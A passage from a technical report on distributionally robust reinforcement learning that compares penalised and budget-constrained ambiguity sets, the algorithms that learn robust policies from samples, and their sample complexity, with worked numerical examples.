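where $u$ is the utility of an outcome and $c$ is a convex cost on distributions. The class contains the hard constraint, which economists call multiple priors and associate with Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, and the KL penalty of Hansen and Sargent. An earlier version of the work, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004), also lists mean–variance preferences as a special case.

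The central axiom in the 2006 paper requires that if two options share a sure component, changing that component does not change their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler's stronger axiom also requires the ranking to stay the same when the stakes shrink. The robot's choice at the platform shows the difference. Under a $\chi^2$ penalty with $\lambda=4$, the edge is worth 8.44 and the ramp 8.5, so the robot takes the ramp. If every payment is halved, the edge is worth 4.36 and the ramp 4.25, so the robot takes the edge. A robot with a fixed budget instead of a penalty makes the same choice at both scales.

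Both forms make caution independent of wealth, so rewards already earned don't affect later decisions, which suits dynamic programming. *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* (Xue, 2012) relaxes this by letting people accept more uncertainty as they grow richer. One of its representations is a variation on Hansen and Sargent's constraint.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, singles out the KL penalty from the larger class by adding Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two options can't depend on outcomes they have in common. KL satisfies this principle because $\mathbb E_0[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ is a sum over outcomes, so common terms cancel when two options are compared. Variance violates it because a shared outcome shifts the mean and so changes how far the other outcomes lie from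 it.

Strzalecki's work also bears on whether doubt about the model differs from risk aversion. If every probability is open to doubt, choices alone can't distinguish a KL penalty from exponential utility. The two lead to different choices once some gambles have known odds. Suppose the warehouse dispatcher assigns jobs by a well-tested random number generator. A robot designed only to guard against errors in its floor model should use the stated odds for those draws, but a risk-averse robot should also penalise their variance. Applying a single $\lambda$ to every transition produces the risk-averse robot. A designer who wants to guard only against model error should make $\lambda$ infinite wherever the odds are known.

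### Which guarantee to want

The constrained guarantee is most useful when the designer can justify a limit on the model's error. If tests show that the slip probability never exceeds 0.19, the designer can promise an average return of at least 8.1. That figure contains no penalty, and an inspector can check it. A penalised value of 8.55 becomes a guaranteed average return only after the designer subtracts the penalty for the true kernel, which requires knowing how wrong the model is.

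The penalty is easier to justify when there is no good basis for choosing a limit on model error. If the budget of 0.09 is a guess, the guarantee of 8.1 looks more certain than it is, and it no longer holds if the true slip probability is 0.2. The penalised guarantee still gives 7.99 in that case. It also tolerates large errors in places the robot seldom visits. Under KL or $\chi^2$, neither guarantee helps if the real environment contains a transition that $P_0$ rules out and the policy can encounter it, because the divergence is then infinite.

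A designer can combine the two formulations by training a policy with a penalty and then computing its constrained value at several budgets. This gives the constrained form's plain guarantee at each of those budgets, without requiring the designer to commit to one budget when choosing the policy. But another policy may have a higher guarantee at the budget that turns out to matter, just as action C had a higher guarantee than the penalised choice B in the earlier example with three actions.

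## Algorithms that learn the robust policy from samples

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows $P_0$. A learning algorithm usually has only sampled transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It could estimate the kernel from these and plan with the estimate, but for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions the table of transition probabilities has $|S|^2|A|$ entries. Model-free algorithms instead learn the score $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state directly, which takes $|S||A|$ entries.

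Q-learning, the best-known model-free algorithm, moves $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ after each transition to a next state $s'$. One next state per update is enough because the errors average out over many transitions. This update learns the ordinary, non-robust score. The robust one-step values $R_\lambda$ and $C_\rho$ are not plain averages of $V$ under $P_0$, so robust algorithms need a different way to estimate the worst case from samples.

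### Why fixing λ helps

Both duals contain an average over $P_0$, so an algorithm can maximise them by stochastic gradient ascent, taking one small step for each sampled next state. In the constrained form it adjusts both $\eta$ and $\lambda$. For a single sample $s'$, the two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\eta}=1-g,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}=f(g)-\rho,\qquad g=(f^*)'\Big(\frac{\eta-V(s')}{\lambda}\Big).$$

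Here $g$ is the factor by which the current $\eta$ and $\lambda$ would multiply the probability of $s'$. The first of these derivatives has mean zero when the altered probabilities sum to one, and the second has mean zero when their divergence from the original probabilities equals the budget.

The trouble starts when $\lambda$ is small. Under $\chi^2$, a sampled slip at the platform edge gives these numbers with $\eta=9$:

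| $\lambda$ | Factor $g$ | Derivative in $\eta$ | Derivative in $\lambda$, before subtracting $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −9 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 91 | −90 | 8,100 |

The derivatives grow without bound as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so a single unlucky sample can move the search far from the solution. Standard convergence proofs for stochastic gradients assume the derivatives are bounded, so Yang and colleagues replaced the limit on model error with a penalty.

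Small multipliers are common in constrained problems. Under $\chi^2$ the best multiplier is $\sigma/(2\sqrt\rho)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the next-state values, so it is zero wherever an action has only one possible outcome. The ramp, for example, is always worth 8.5, so its best multiplier is zero under every budget. An algorithm could keep $\lambda$ above a positive floor, but the designer would have to know how low to set the floor to avoid distorting the answer.

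With a fixed penalty weight, only $\eta$ remains. Yang's group prove that its derivative is then at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)+1/(1-\gamma)}{\lambda m}$$

in absolute value. The algorithm confines $\eta$ to an interval $\Theta$ of width $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$, and $m$ measures how strongly $f$ curves. The proof assumes that the best $\eta$ lies in a known bounded interval and that the slope of the dual changes smoothly there. Both assumptions hold for $\chi^2$, with $m=2$. Under KL the slope is smooth only on a bounded interval, and the constant can deteriorate exponentially as $\lambda$ falls.

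The bound still grows like $1/\lambda$, so a strong adversary produces large gradients under a penalty too. With a penalty, however, the designer chooses $\lambda$ and can keep it away from zero at every state and action.

A TV budget doesn't have this problem. Its dual has only one unknown, the clipping level $\eta$, and the one-sample derivative is $1-\rho$ if $V(s')$ exceeds $\eta$ and $-\rho$ if it does not. KL and $\chi^2$ budgets also allow one variable to be eliminated. For $\chi^2$ this leaves

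$$C_\rho(V)=\sup_\eta\Big\{\eta-\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb E_0\big[(\eta-V)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

Eliminating a variable avoids unbounded gradients but makes the gradient estimates biased. The square root is then outside the average, as the logarithm is under KL, and the square root of a single sample is a biased estimate of the square root of the average.

### Q-learning with an inner loop

Yang and colleagues build their algorithm on a simulator that can return a next state for any state and action. Each round has four steps:

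1. Compute $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$ and clip it to the range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. For each state–action pair, set $\eta=0$ and draw $T'$ next states. After each draw, move $\eta$ along its derivative and return it to $\Theta$ if it has left.
3. Draw one more next state $s'$ and compute $J=\eta-\lambda f^*\big((\eta-V(s'))/\lambda\big)$.
4. Move $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r+\gamma J$.

At the edge under $\chi^2$ with $\lambda=5$, the inner loop should settle at $\eta=9$. A success then gives $J=9.95$ and a slip gives $J=-4.05$. These average 8.55, the correct penalised value, although the robot could never receive either value itself. If the inner loop stopped at its starting point, $\eta=0$, the average would be 4.5. Any wrong $\eta$ gives too low an average, so stopping early undervalues the action.

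The algorithm stores one $Q$ and one $\eta$ for each state-action pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 20,000 numbers, compared with 10 million for a full transition table. The reduction is smaller if each action leads to only a few next states, since a sparse table needs no entries for the rest. The algorithm discards its inner-loop samples and draws new ones in every round.

A second version learns from one continuous trajectory, without a resettable simulator. It updates $Q$ and $\eta$ together, but only for the state-action pair just visited. The step size for $\eta$ shrinks like $t^{-2/3}$, more slowly than the $1/t$ step size for $Q$, so $\eta$ can adjust as the values change. The proof requires the dual to curve enough around its maximum, which it does under $\chi^2$, and the trajectory to keep returning to every pair.

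Yang's group tested both versions on a chain of ten states with $\gamma=0.9$. One action keeps the agent in its current state with probability $p$ and otherwise moves it to the next state, while the other reverses these probabilities. Every state gives a reward of 1 except the last, which gives no reward and has no exit. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 and repeated each run 100 times.

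In the simulator version, runs with a smaller $\lambda$ started slightly faster but ended with larger errors. The researchers attribute part of this pattern to inaccurate values of $\eta$, whose effect grows with $1/\lambda$. Raising $T'$ from 10 to 100 reduced the error.

For the trajectory version, they added a transition from the last state to the first. The algorithm converged for large $\lambda$ but trained poorly at $\lambda=0.5$, which they attribute to the learning rate. The formulas support this explanation. Their step size for $\eta$ is proportional to $\lambda+1/(1-\gamma)$, and the maximum curvature of the $\chi^2$ dual is $1/(2\lambda)$. The product of these is about ten times larger at $\lambda=0.5$ than at $\lambda=10$, so early steps are much more likely to overshoot. The targets for $Q$ are also noisier when $\lambda$ is small. At the edge, for example, the value of $J$ after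 a slip falls from −4.05 to −40.5 when $\lambda$ is lowered from 5 to 0.5.

The experiment confirms that the method works for moderate penalties. It does not include a constrained algorithm, so it does not show how much the unbounded gradients would matter in practice.

### Learning under a budget without a stored model

Constrained Q-learning can also work without a transition table. One such method, distributionally robust Q-learning (Liu et al., 2022), estimates $C_\rho$ directly instead of maximising the dual one sample at a time.

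The obvious way to estimate the robust value is to draw $n$ next states, treat their frequencies as the nominal distribution and solve the constrained problem for it. This estimate is too optimistic on average because a small sample often contains no bad outcome. For the edge under a KL budget of 0.1, the true value is 7.43, but the estimate averages 9 with one draw and 8.60 with two.

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias by estimating the corrections between successive sample sizes. The algorithm picks a random level $N$ with probability $p_N$ and draws $2^{N+1}$ next states. It solves the constrained problem once for the whole sample, giving $\hat C_{\text{all}}$, and once for each half, giving $\hat C_1$ and $\hat C_2$. The estimate is

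$$V(s'_1)+\frac{1}{p_N}\Big[\hat C_{\text{all}}-\tfrac12\big(\hat C_1+\hat C_2\big)\Big],$$

where $s'_1$ is the first next state drawn. The bracket estimates the effect of doubling the sample from $2^N$ to $2^{N+1}$. Dividing by $p_N$ makes up for the levels that the algorithm did not pick, so the average over levels adds all the corrections and equals $C_\rho$. Q-learning can then use this estimate in place of $J$.

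The level probabilities $p_N$ must fall fast enough to keep the average number of draws finite, but slowly enough that dividing by $p_N$ doesn't make the estimate too variable. With $p_N=0.6\times0.4^N$, an update needs six draws on average, though about one update in a hundred needs 64 or more. The method also needs a simulator that can return many next states from the same state and action.

Yang and colleagues object that it relies on an "oracle" that solves each constrained problem exactly, which they say usually does not exist in practice. This objection is weak for the divergences in this report. For a finite sample, searching over one number in a known interval solves the problem with a KL budget, and sorting the next states solves the TV problem exactly. Both take more computation than a single gradient step, but they are ordinary calculations.

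### Learning the exponential instead of the value

When there are too many states to list in a table, algorithms instead fit a function, such as a neural network, that predicts the score from a description of the state and action. Fitted Q-iteration does this with a fixed dataset. In each round, it computes a target from every recorded transition and fits a new function to the targets by least squares.

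The KL penalty has a closed form, $R_\lambda=-\lambda\log\mathbb E_0[e^{-V/\lambda}]$, but it fails as a regression target when computed from single transitions. Each transition has only one next state $s'$, so the target reduces to $-\lambda\log e^{-V(s')/\lambda}=V(s')$. Least squares would average these targets and return the non-robust value, which is 9 at the edge instead of the robust value of 7.53.

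Robust fitted-Z iteration (RFZI), by Zhang and colleagues, fits the average inside the logarithm:

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big],\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\log Z(s,a).$$

The algorithm starts with $Z=1$ everywhere. In each round, it uses the current $Z$ to score the actions available at each recorded next state, takes the best score as $V(s')$ and computes the target $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$. It then fits a new $Z$ to these targets and takes the logarithm only after the fit. At the edge with $\lambda=5$, the targets are 0.135 after a success and 1 after a slip. They average 0.222, and $-5\log0.222$ gives 7.53.

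RFZI fits only one function and does not search for $\eta$, but it needs the reward for every action at each next state, including actions missing from the data. Finding the best action is easy only when there are few actions, and Zhang's group note that the method may suit small action spaces best.

A small $\lambda$ also causes numerical trouble here. With $\lambda=5$, a next state worth 50 has $Z=e^{-10}$, or 0.000045. If the fitted $Z$ is too high by 0.001, taking the logarithm gives a value of about 34 instead of 50. The same error at the edge changes the value by only 0.02. Least squares weights the two errors equally, so a fit that looks accurate can badly undervalue the best states.

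Zhang's group tested RFZI with a three-layer network on a 100-state version of their circular environment. The learned policies came close to the optimum. Training became less stable as $\lambda$ fell, and the results depended on careful tuning of the learning rate and batch size. A typical run of 2,000 rounds, with 500 batches each, took about five hours on a machine with a 32-core processor and an Nvidia A100 graphics card. An environment this small is easy to solve exactly when the kernel is known, so this experiment is a test of the function fitting rather than the speed.

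### Learning the dual variable as a function

Most divergences lack a closed form like KL's. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, handle a broad class of them by fitting a second function, $h(s,a)$, that predicts the best $\eta$ for each pair. Their algorithm, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration (RPQ), alternates two fits on the same dataset. The first chooses $h$ to minimise the average of

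$$\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{h(s,a)-V(s')}{\lambda}\Big)-h(s,a)$$

over the recorded transitions. The second holds $h$ fixed and fits $Q$ by least squares to the targets

$$r(s,a)+\gamma h(s,a)-\gamma\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{h(s,a)-V(s')}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Fitting one function $h$ can replace a separate search at every state-action pair because the adversary's problems are independent under $(s,a)$-rectangularity. If $h$ can take any value at each pair, the function with the lowest average loss is also the best choice at each pair. A fitted function only approximates that best choice, and its errors make $Q$ too low, as a poor inner loop does. Unlike RFZI, RPQ uses only rewards that appear in the data.

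The second function, $h$, is useful under $\chi^2$ because no closed form there covers every $\lambda$. For the edge at $\lambda=5$, $h$ should learn the mean next-state value, which is 9. Under KL, RFZI avoids fitting a second function.

The constrained form can use the same idea when its dual has bounded gradients. Panaganti and other co-authors had already developed a version for total variation budgets in 2022, in which the second function is trained to output the clipping level.

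An algorithm limited to a fixed dataset also can't learn what happens after actions that the data rarely contain. Panaganti and colleagues therefore add a hybrid method, HyTQ, for the TV penalty. In each round, HyTQ runs its current policy in the nominal environment, adds the new transitions to the old data and refits both functions backwards from the last time step. The old data then need to cover only the situations that the best robust policy reaches in the nominal environment, whereas RPQ's general guarantee requires data on every situation that any policy might reach, including under altered kernels.

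HyTQ assumes a fail-state that gives no reward and cannot be left, so the lowest value is known to be zero. Under TV, the loss for $h$ then reduces to the average of $-\min\{h(s,a),V(s')\}$, with $h$ restricted to the range from 0 to $\lambda$. This loss never rises as $h$ increases, so $h=\lambda$ is always a best choice. An implementation can therefore skip fitting $h$ and cap the next-state values at $\lambda$. Under a TV budget, however, the best clipping level varies between state-action pairs, so $h$ has to be learned. The paper suggests that HyTQ would extend to TV budgets with a similar guarantee.

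The paper leaves the hybrid problem open for other divergences. The current method of proof would require online samples from the worst-case kernel for these divergences. Without those samples, the guarantee would deteriorate exponentially with the horizon. RPQ and HyTQ come with proofs but no experiments.

### Linear features and measured running times

Tang and colleagues use the hidden-factor model described earlier, in which each next-state distribution mixes $d$ unknown factors with known weights. The conditional average of any function of the next state is then a linear combination of these weights, and each coefficient is the function's average under one factor. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, estimates all $d$ of these averages together.

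Their algorithm, robust regularised pessimistic value iteration (R2PVI), works backwards from the last step with a fixed dataset. The calculation at each step depends on the divergence:

- Under TV, it caps the next-state values at $V_{\min}+\lambda$ and runs one regression.
- Under KL, it regresses $e^{-V/\lambda}$ and takes the logarithm afterwards, with a floor to keep the estimate positive.
- Under $\chi^2$, it estimates the mean and the mean square of the clipped values, and searches for the best clipping level for each factor.

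It then lowers the score of actions that the data cover poorly. This pessimism protects against estimation error, in addition to the protection that the adversary provides against a change in the environment.

Tang's group measured running times with different numbers of features on a simulated American put option, a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at a fixed price of 100 at any time before the contract expires. The asset's price rises or falls by 2% at each of 20 steps, and the policy decides whether to sell or wait. They trained each algorithm five times on a laptop-class processor and averaged the times. R2PVI took about as long as PEVI, a comparable algorithm without an adversary, and less time than two constrained algorithms, DRPVI for TV and DRVI-L for KL.

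The paper attributes the computational saving to the closed forms under TV and KL. The constrained algorithms search for a dual variable separately for every factor at every step, so the extra computation grows with both the number of features and the horizon. R2PVI needs a similar search under $\chi^2$, so the explanation does not apply there.

The penalty's speed advantage also depends on how the constrained algorithm searches. General-purpose heuristics such as the Nelder–Mead method become slow when there are many searches. Under a TV budget, the estimated objective for each factor is piecewise linear, with breakpoints at the recorded next-state values, so a program can sort these values once and find the exact maximum in a single pass. He's group used a related shortcut for tables and found little difference in training time between the penalised and constrained TV forms. The penalty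 makes fast code easier to write, but comparing it with a slow constrained algorithm can exaggerate its speed advantage.

### Policy gradients and the worst-case kernel

Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly instead of deriving them from scores, which suits large or continuous action spaces. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the penalised value is

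$$\nabla_\theta V^{\theta}(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta,\widehat P^{\theta}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tQ^\theta(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Here $\widehat P^\theta$ is the worst-case kernel for the current policy. The formula is the same as for an ordinary MDP, except that the trajectories come from $\widehat P^\theta$ instead of $P_0$. It contains no term for the adversary's reaction to a change in the policy, because the adversary has already minimised its objective and a small change to its kernel has no first-order effect on that objective.

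Zhang's group prove that any policy at which the gradient allows no improvement is globally optimal if the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and the process visits every state with positive probability. Under these conditions, gradient ascent can't stop at a poor local optimum, even though the value is not a concave function of the policy. The proof covers both the hard constraint and the penalty.

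They also bound the number of steps. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, it is enough to take

$$K\ge\frac{16\,|A|\,M^4}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $M$ is at least the reciprocal of the smallest discounted share of time spent in any state. With 14 states, three actions, a uniform start and $\gamma=0.9$, $M=140$ is large enough, and the bound then asks for about $2\times10^{16}$ steps to reach an accuracy of 0.1. In their 14-state environment, exact gradient ascent with a much larger step size found the optimal policy in 67 to 234 steps. The theorem is useful for ruling out bad stopping points, but it says little about speed.

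These runs used exact gradients. Estimating the gradient from data is much harder because the recorded trajectories come from $P_0$ rather than the worst-case kernel. An algorithm could reweight them, but each trajectory's weight is the product of its step weights. At the edge under KL with $\lambda=5$, a slip has weight 4.51 and a success 0.61, and the average squared weight is 2.37. After ten independent crossings, the average squared weight of a trajectory is about 5,500, so thousands of recorded trajectories provide roughly as much information as one drawn from the worst-case kernel.

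With a resettable simulator, the algorithm can approximately sample from the worst-case kernel by drawing many candidate next states at each step and keeping one with probability proportional to $e^{-V/\lambda}$. This requires many simulator calls for each step of the trajectory. Zhang's group concluded that such sampling was too difficult in general and developed RFZI instead.

### When policy gradients get stuck

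*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the best robust policy when the ambiguity set is not rectangular, even if it contains only two kernels. Several earlier papers had claimed that they were, relying on subgradient dominance, the property that every stationary point is globally optimal. A subgradient replaces the gradient where the worst-case kernel switches and the objective has a kink.

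Their counterexample has three states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, and the goal is to minimise cost. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. The second policy is nevertheless a strict local minimum. If subgradient descent starts there with a small enough step size $\eta$, every action probability stays within $3\eta$ of its starting value.

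A construction with the same two costs shows how this can happen. Leaving a state $c$ costs 1, and the process starts in $c$ with probability 0.1 and in each of states 1 and 2 with probability 0.45. The first action always swaps states 1 and 2. Under the first kernel, the second action moves state 1 to $c$ and keeps state 2 where it is, and $c$ leads to state 2. The second kernel is the same with states 1 and 2 interchanged.

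A policy that always takes the second action incurs at most one cost after the start. If it instead takes the first action one time in a hundred, the process sometimes leaves its safe state and goes through $c$ again under either kernel, and the worst-case cost rises to 0.572. A policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 has a cost of 1.44. Gradient descent would have to pass through these higher costs to reach the policy with a cost of 0.1.

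At the bad policy, the two kernels are equally harmful and their gradients point in conflicting directions. This cannot happen when a policy has a unique worst-case kernel $P$, because the robust gradient is then the ordinary gradient under $P$. If that gradient allows no improvement, the policy is optimal for $P$, provided the process can start in any state. Every other policy has at least as high a cost under $P$, and its worst-case cost is at least as high as that, so the first policy is robustly optimal.

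A KL or $\chi^2$ penalty makes the worst-case model unique at every state the policy reaches, because a strictly convex penalty gives each one-step problem a single solution. A TV penalty can produce ties, as it does for the edge at $\lambda=10$. Kitamura and colleagues list regularised robust MDPs among the problems where subgradient dominance holds.

This advantage of the penalty is limited, because constrained problems with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets also have the property, by a different argument based on robust action scores, and so do hidden-factor models. It is not known whether the property holds for all $s$-rectangular sets. Outside these structures, a penalty helps only if it removes the ties. For example, if the adversary must choose between two fixed kernels, both can still be equally good for it after each is penalised.

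Better optimisation methods can't solve every such case efficiently. Kitamura's group prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy can be NP-hard for a finite set of kernels. It can also be NP-hard when the finite kernel set is $(s,a)$-rectangular but the cost functions come from a separate set without that structure. This second case includes some robust problems with safety constraints.

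### Kernel penalties and policy penalties in deep learning

The entropy and KL terms common in deep reinforcement learning usually act on the policy, not on the kernel. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ and with a KL penalty on the kernel, the two softened values are

$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}.$$

The first sum runs over actions and gives at least the best action's score, while the second runs over next states and gives at most the nominal average. At the platform, where the edge is worth 9 on average and the ramp 8.5, an entropy bonus with $\alpha=1$ gives a value of 9.47, and the robot takes the edge 62% of the time. A kernel penalty with $\lambda=5$ lowers the edge's value to 7.53, so the robot always takes the ramp.

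Recent methods described in similar vocabulary differ in whether they act on the policy or the transition dynamics. The terms in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* act on the policy, while *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* places its ambiguity set around the transition dynamics. RFZI also acts on the transition kernel, through its exponential targets. Some algorithms penalise the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one, but this term only limits the size of each update and vanishes once the policy stops changing.

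A single method can use both kinds of term. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy regulariser can be treated as part of the reward, so their equivalence between robustness and risk aversion still holds for a given policy. With the regulariser, the optimal policy may be random.

In a deterministic simulator, a KL or $\chi^2$ penalty on the kernel has no effect, but an entropy bonus still changes the policy. Many physics simulators are deterministic unless the designer adds noise. RFZI would learn the ordinary policy at every $\lambda$ in such a simulator. If the designer added noise, the noise model would determine which errors the adversary could exploit.

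## How much data each formulation needs

A policy learned from samples depends on an estimate of $P_0$, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the robust values. The sample complexity is the number of sampled transitions a learner needs so that, with high probability, its policy's robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An upper bound comes from an algorithm that succeeds with a given number of samples, and a lower bound comes from a hard problem on which every algorithm fails with fewer. The rate is settled when the two bounds match, but a gap between them may only mean that the proofs are loose. The formulas below omit constants and logarithmic factors, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

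### Budgets, with a simulator

With a resettable simulator, or generative model, the learner never has to search for informative states. Ordinary reinforcement learning then needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, or about a million per state–action pair for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The table gives the factor by which a budget changes this number. Chen and colleagues present the TV and $\chi^2$ results, and Wang and colleagues prove the KL results, in which $p$ is the smallest positive nominal probability. The last column uses $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$.

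| Budget | Sufficient | Necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | $\dfrac{1-\gamma}{\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}$ | the same | 0.1 |
| $\chi^2$ | $1+\dfrac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}}{1-\gamma}$ | $1+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$ | 11 to 33 |
| KL, $\rho\le1$ | $\min\Big\{e^{2\rho/p},\,1+\dfrac{2\sqrt\rho}{p},\,\dfrac2p\Big\}+\dfrac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}$ | $\max\Big\{1,\dfrac{\rho e^\rho}{1-\gamma},\dfrac{\rho^2(1-\gamma)}{p}\Big\}$ | 11 to 39 |
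| KL, $1\le\rho<\log(1/p)$ | $\dfrac1p+\dfrac{e^\rho}{1-\gamma}$ | as above | – |

The KL lower bound applies from $\rho=1-\gamma$ upwards. Below that, the proved minimum is the ordinary rate.

When the TV budget exceeds $1-\gamma$, the hardest problems therefore need less data than in ordinary learning. The adversary can send the process from any state to the worst state with probability $\rho$, which limits the gap between the best and worst values to at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$. In the example, this limit is 9.2 instead of 100, and the narrower range reduces noise.

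A $\chi^2$ budget does not have this effect, and it also magnifies estimation errors. Suppose an action is worth 10, or 0 if the robot slips. If the learner estimates a slip probability of 0.002 when the truth is 0.001, the ordinary value and the TV value are both wrong by 0.01. The $\chi^2$ value with $\rho=0.1$ is wrong by 0.051, because the standard deviation changes steeply with the slip probability when that probability is small. Chen and colleagues conclude that a $\chi^2$ budget never reduces the sample complexity. Yang and colleagues had inferred the opposite in a 2022 paper from a weaker lower bound, which fell as $\rho$ grew.

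These comparisons concern the hardest problem under each criterion, and a particular problem can behave differently. For example, a robot earns nothing in its first state and stays there with probability 0.89 at each step. Otherwise it moves to a second state, which pays 1 per step for ever. With $\gamma=0.99$, the learner needs this many samples from the first state to estimate its value with a standard error of 1:

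| Adversary | Samples |
|---|---|
| none | 480 |
| TV budget of 0.1, any transition allowed | 57,000 |
| TV budget of 0.1, only transitions in $P_0$ allowed | 610,000 |

Robustness requires more data here because the adversary raises the probability of staying to 0.99, where small estimation errors matter far more. The last row also shows that TV reduces the data needed only if the adversary can add transitions. Otherwise, the second state keeps its full value of 100, and the argument that values span a narrow range no longer applies.

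For long-run average reward, there is no $1-\gamma$ to measure the horizon. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound of $SA\,\mathrm{Span}^2/(p^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples under its conditions on the budget, where $\mathrm{Span}$ is the largest difference between the relative values $u$ of two states. Estimating only the best average, without finding a policy, takes fewer samples, by a factor of $p$.

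### From ordinary learning to the worst path

Under a KL budget, the data requirement rises with $\rho$ and then collapses. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.1$, Wang's bounds give the following picture:

- Up to $\rho=(1-\gamma)^2=0.0001$, learning takes no more data than in an ordinary MDP.
- Between 0.0001 and 1, the requirement grows, but the upper and lower bounds differ by up to a factor of about 10.
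- From 1 to $\log10\approx2.30$, the bounds agree again, and the requirement is about $100e^\rho$ times the ordinary one. At $\rho=2$ that is more than 700 million samples per pair for $\varepsilon=1$.
- From 2.30 onwards, the requirement is of order $1/p=10$ samples per pair, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

The last regime is the worst-path problem, in which only the worst possible next state matters. The learner must learn which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Seeing a transition of probability 0.1 at least once, with 99% confidence, requires 44 draws. Wang's group takes the $SA/p$ rate from earlier work on worst-path learning.

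The learner must know that it is in this regime to benefit fully. Suppose the budget is exactly 2.30 and the recorded slip frequency is 0.05. Making a slip certain in the estimated model takes a divergence of 3.0, more than the budget allows, so an algorithm that applies the budget to its estimate leaves the robot some chance of success. An algorithm that takes the minimum over all observed next states gets the right answer at once.

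The same collapse occurs when the $\chi^2$ budget is at least $1/p-1$. This is consistent with the $\chi^2$ lower bound growing without limit in $\rho$, because that bound allows smaller nominal probabilities as $\rho$ increases.

When $p$ is very small, the KL rate is much less certain. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the bounds differ by at most a factor of order $\max\{1/(1-\gamma),(1-\gamma)/p\}$, but the bounds in their tables can differ by a larger factor, $\sqrt{1-\gamma}/p$, just below $\rho=1-\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.0001$, the factor is 1,000 instead of 100.

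### Penalties, with a simulator

A KL penalty never reaches an exact worst-path regime, because its adversary never removes an outcome. If the worst next state has nominal probability $p$, the one-step value for small $\lambda$ is close to

$$V_{\min}+\lambda\log\frac1p.$$

The value still depends on the probability $p$ of the bad outcome, so the learner has to estimate $p$. After $N$ samples, the error in the value is about $\lambda/\sqrt{pN}$. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\lambda^2/(p\varepsilon^2)$ samples, provided that this is enough to observe the bad outcome several times. This requirement falls smoothly as $\lambda$ shrinks, whereas a KL budget produces a sudden drop.

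For the $\chi^2$ penalty, the 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues gives bounds in both directions. Their upper bound on the error in the optimal value, with $n$ samples per pair, corresponds to a total of

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^6},\ \frac{\lambda^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big\}$$

samples. It is smallest at $\lambda=1/(1-\gamma)$, where it is still $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the ordinary rate. Their lower bound is the ordinary rate multiplied by $\lambda^2$ for $\lambda$ below the order of $1-\gamma$, and above that by

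$$\min\Big\{\frac1{16},\ \frac{\lambda\gamma(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma-1}\Big\}.$$

The upper bound grows with $\lambda^2$ once $\lambda$ is large. This growth cannot be real, because a large $\lambda$ makes the adversary nearly powerless. Under $\chi^2$, the adversary lowers the one-step value by at most $\mathrm{Var}_0(V)/(4\lambda)$, and the variance is at most $1/(4(1-\gamma)^2)$. Over the whole future, the loss for any policy is at most

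$$\frac{\gamma}{16\lambda(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

If the adversary lowers any policy's value by less than $\varepsilon/2$, a learner can ignore it and find a policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the ordinary optimum, which will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the penalised optimum. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this works once $\lambda$ reaches about $125{,}000$. Ordinary learning then takes about 4 million samples per state-action pair, while the upper bound gives 160 trillion.

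A one-step calculation shows that a small $\lambda$ does not generally mean a small sample complexity, contrary to what Yang and colleagues expect. Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.99 and 0 with probability 0.01, as can happen with $\gamma=0.99$. The table gives the approximate number of samples needed for a standard error of 1 in the penalised value.

| $\lambda$ | $\chi^2$ penalty | KL penalty |
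|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 153 | 282 |
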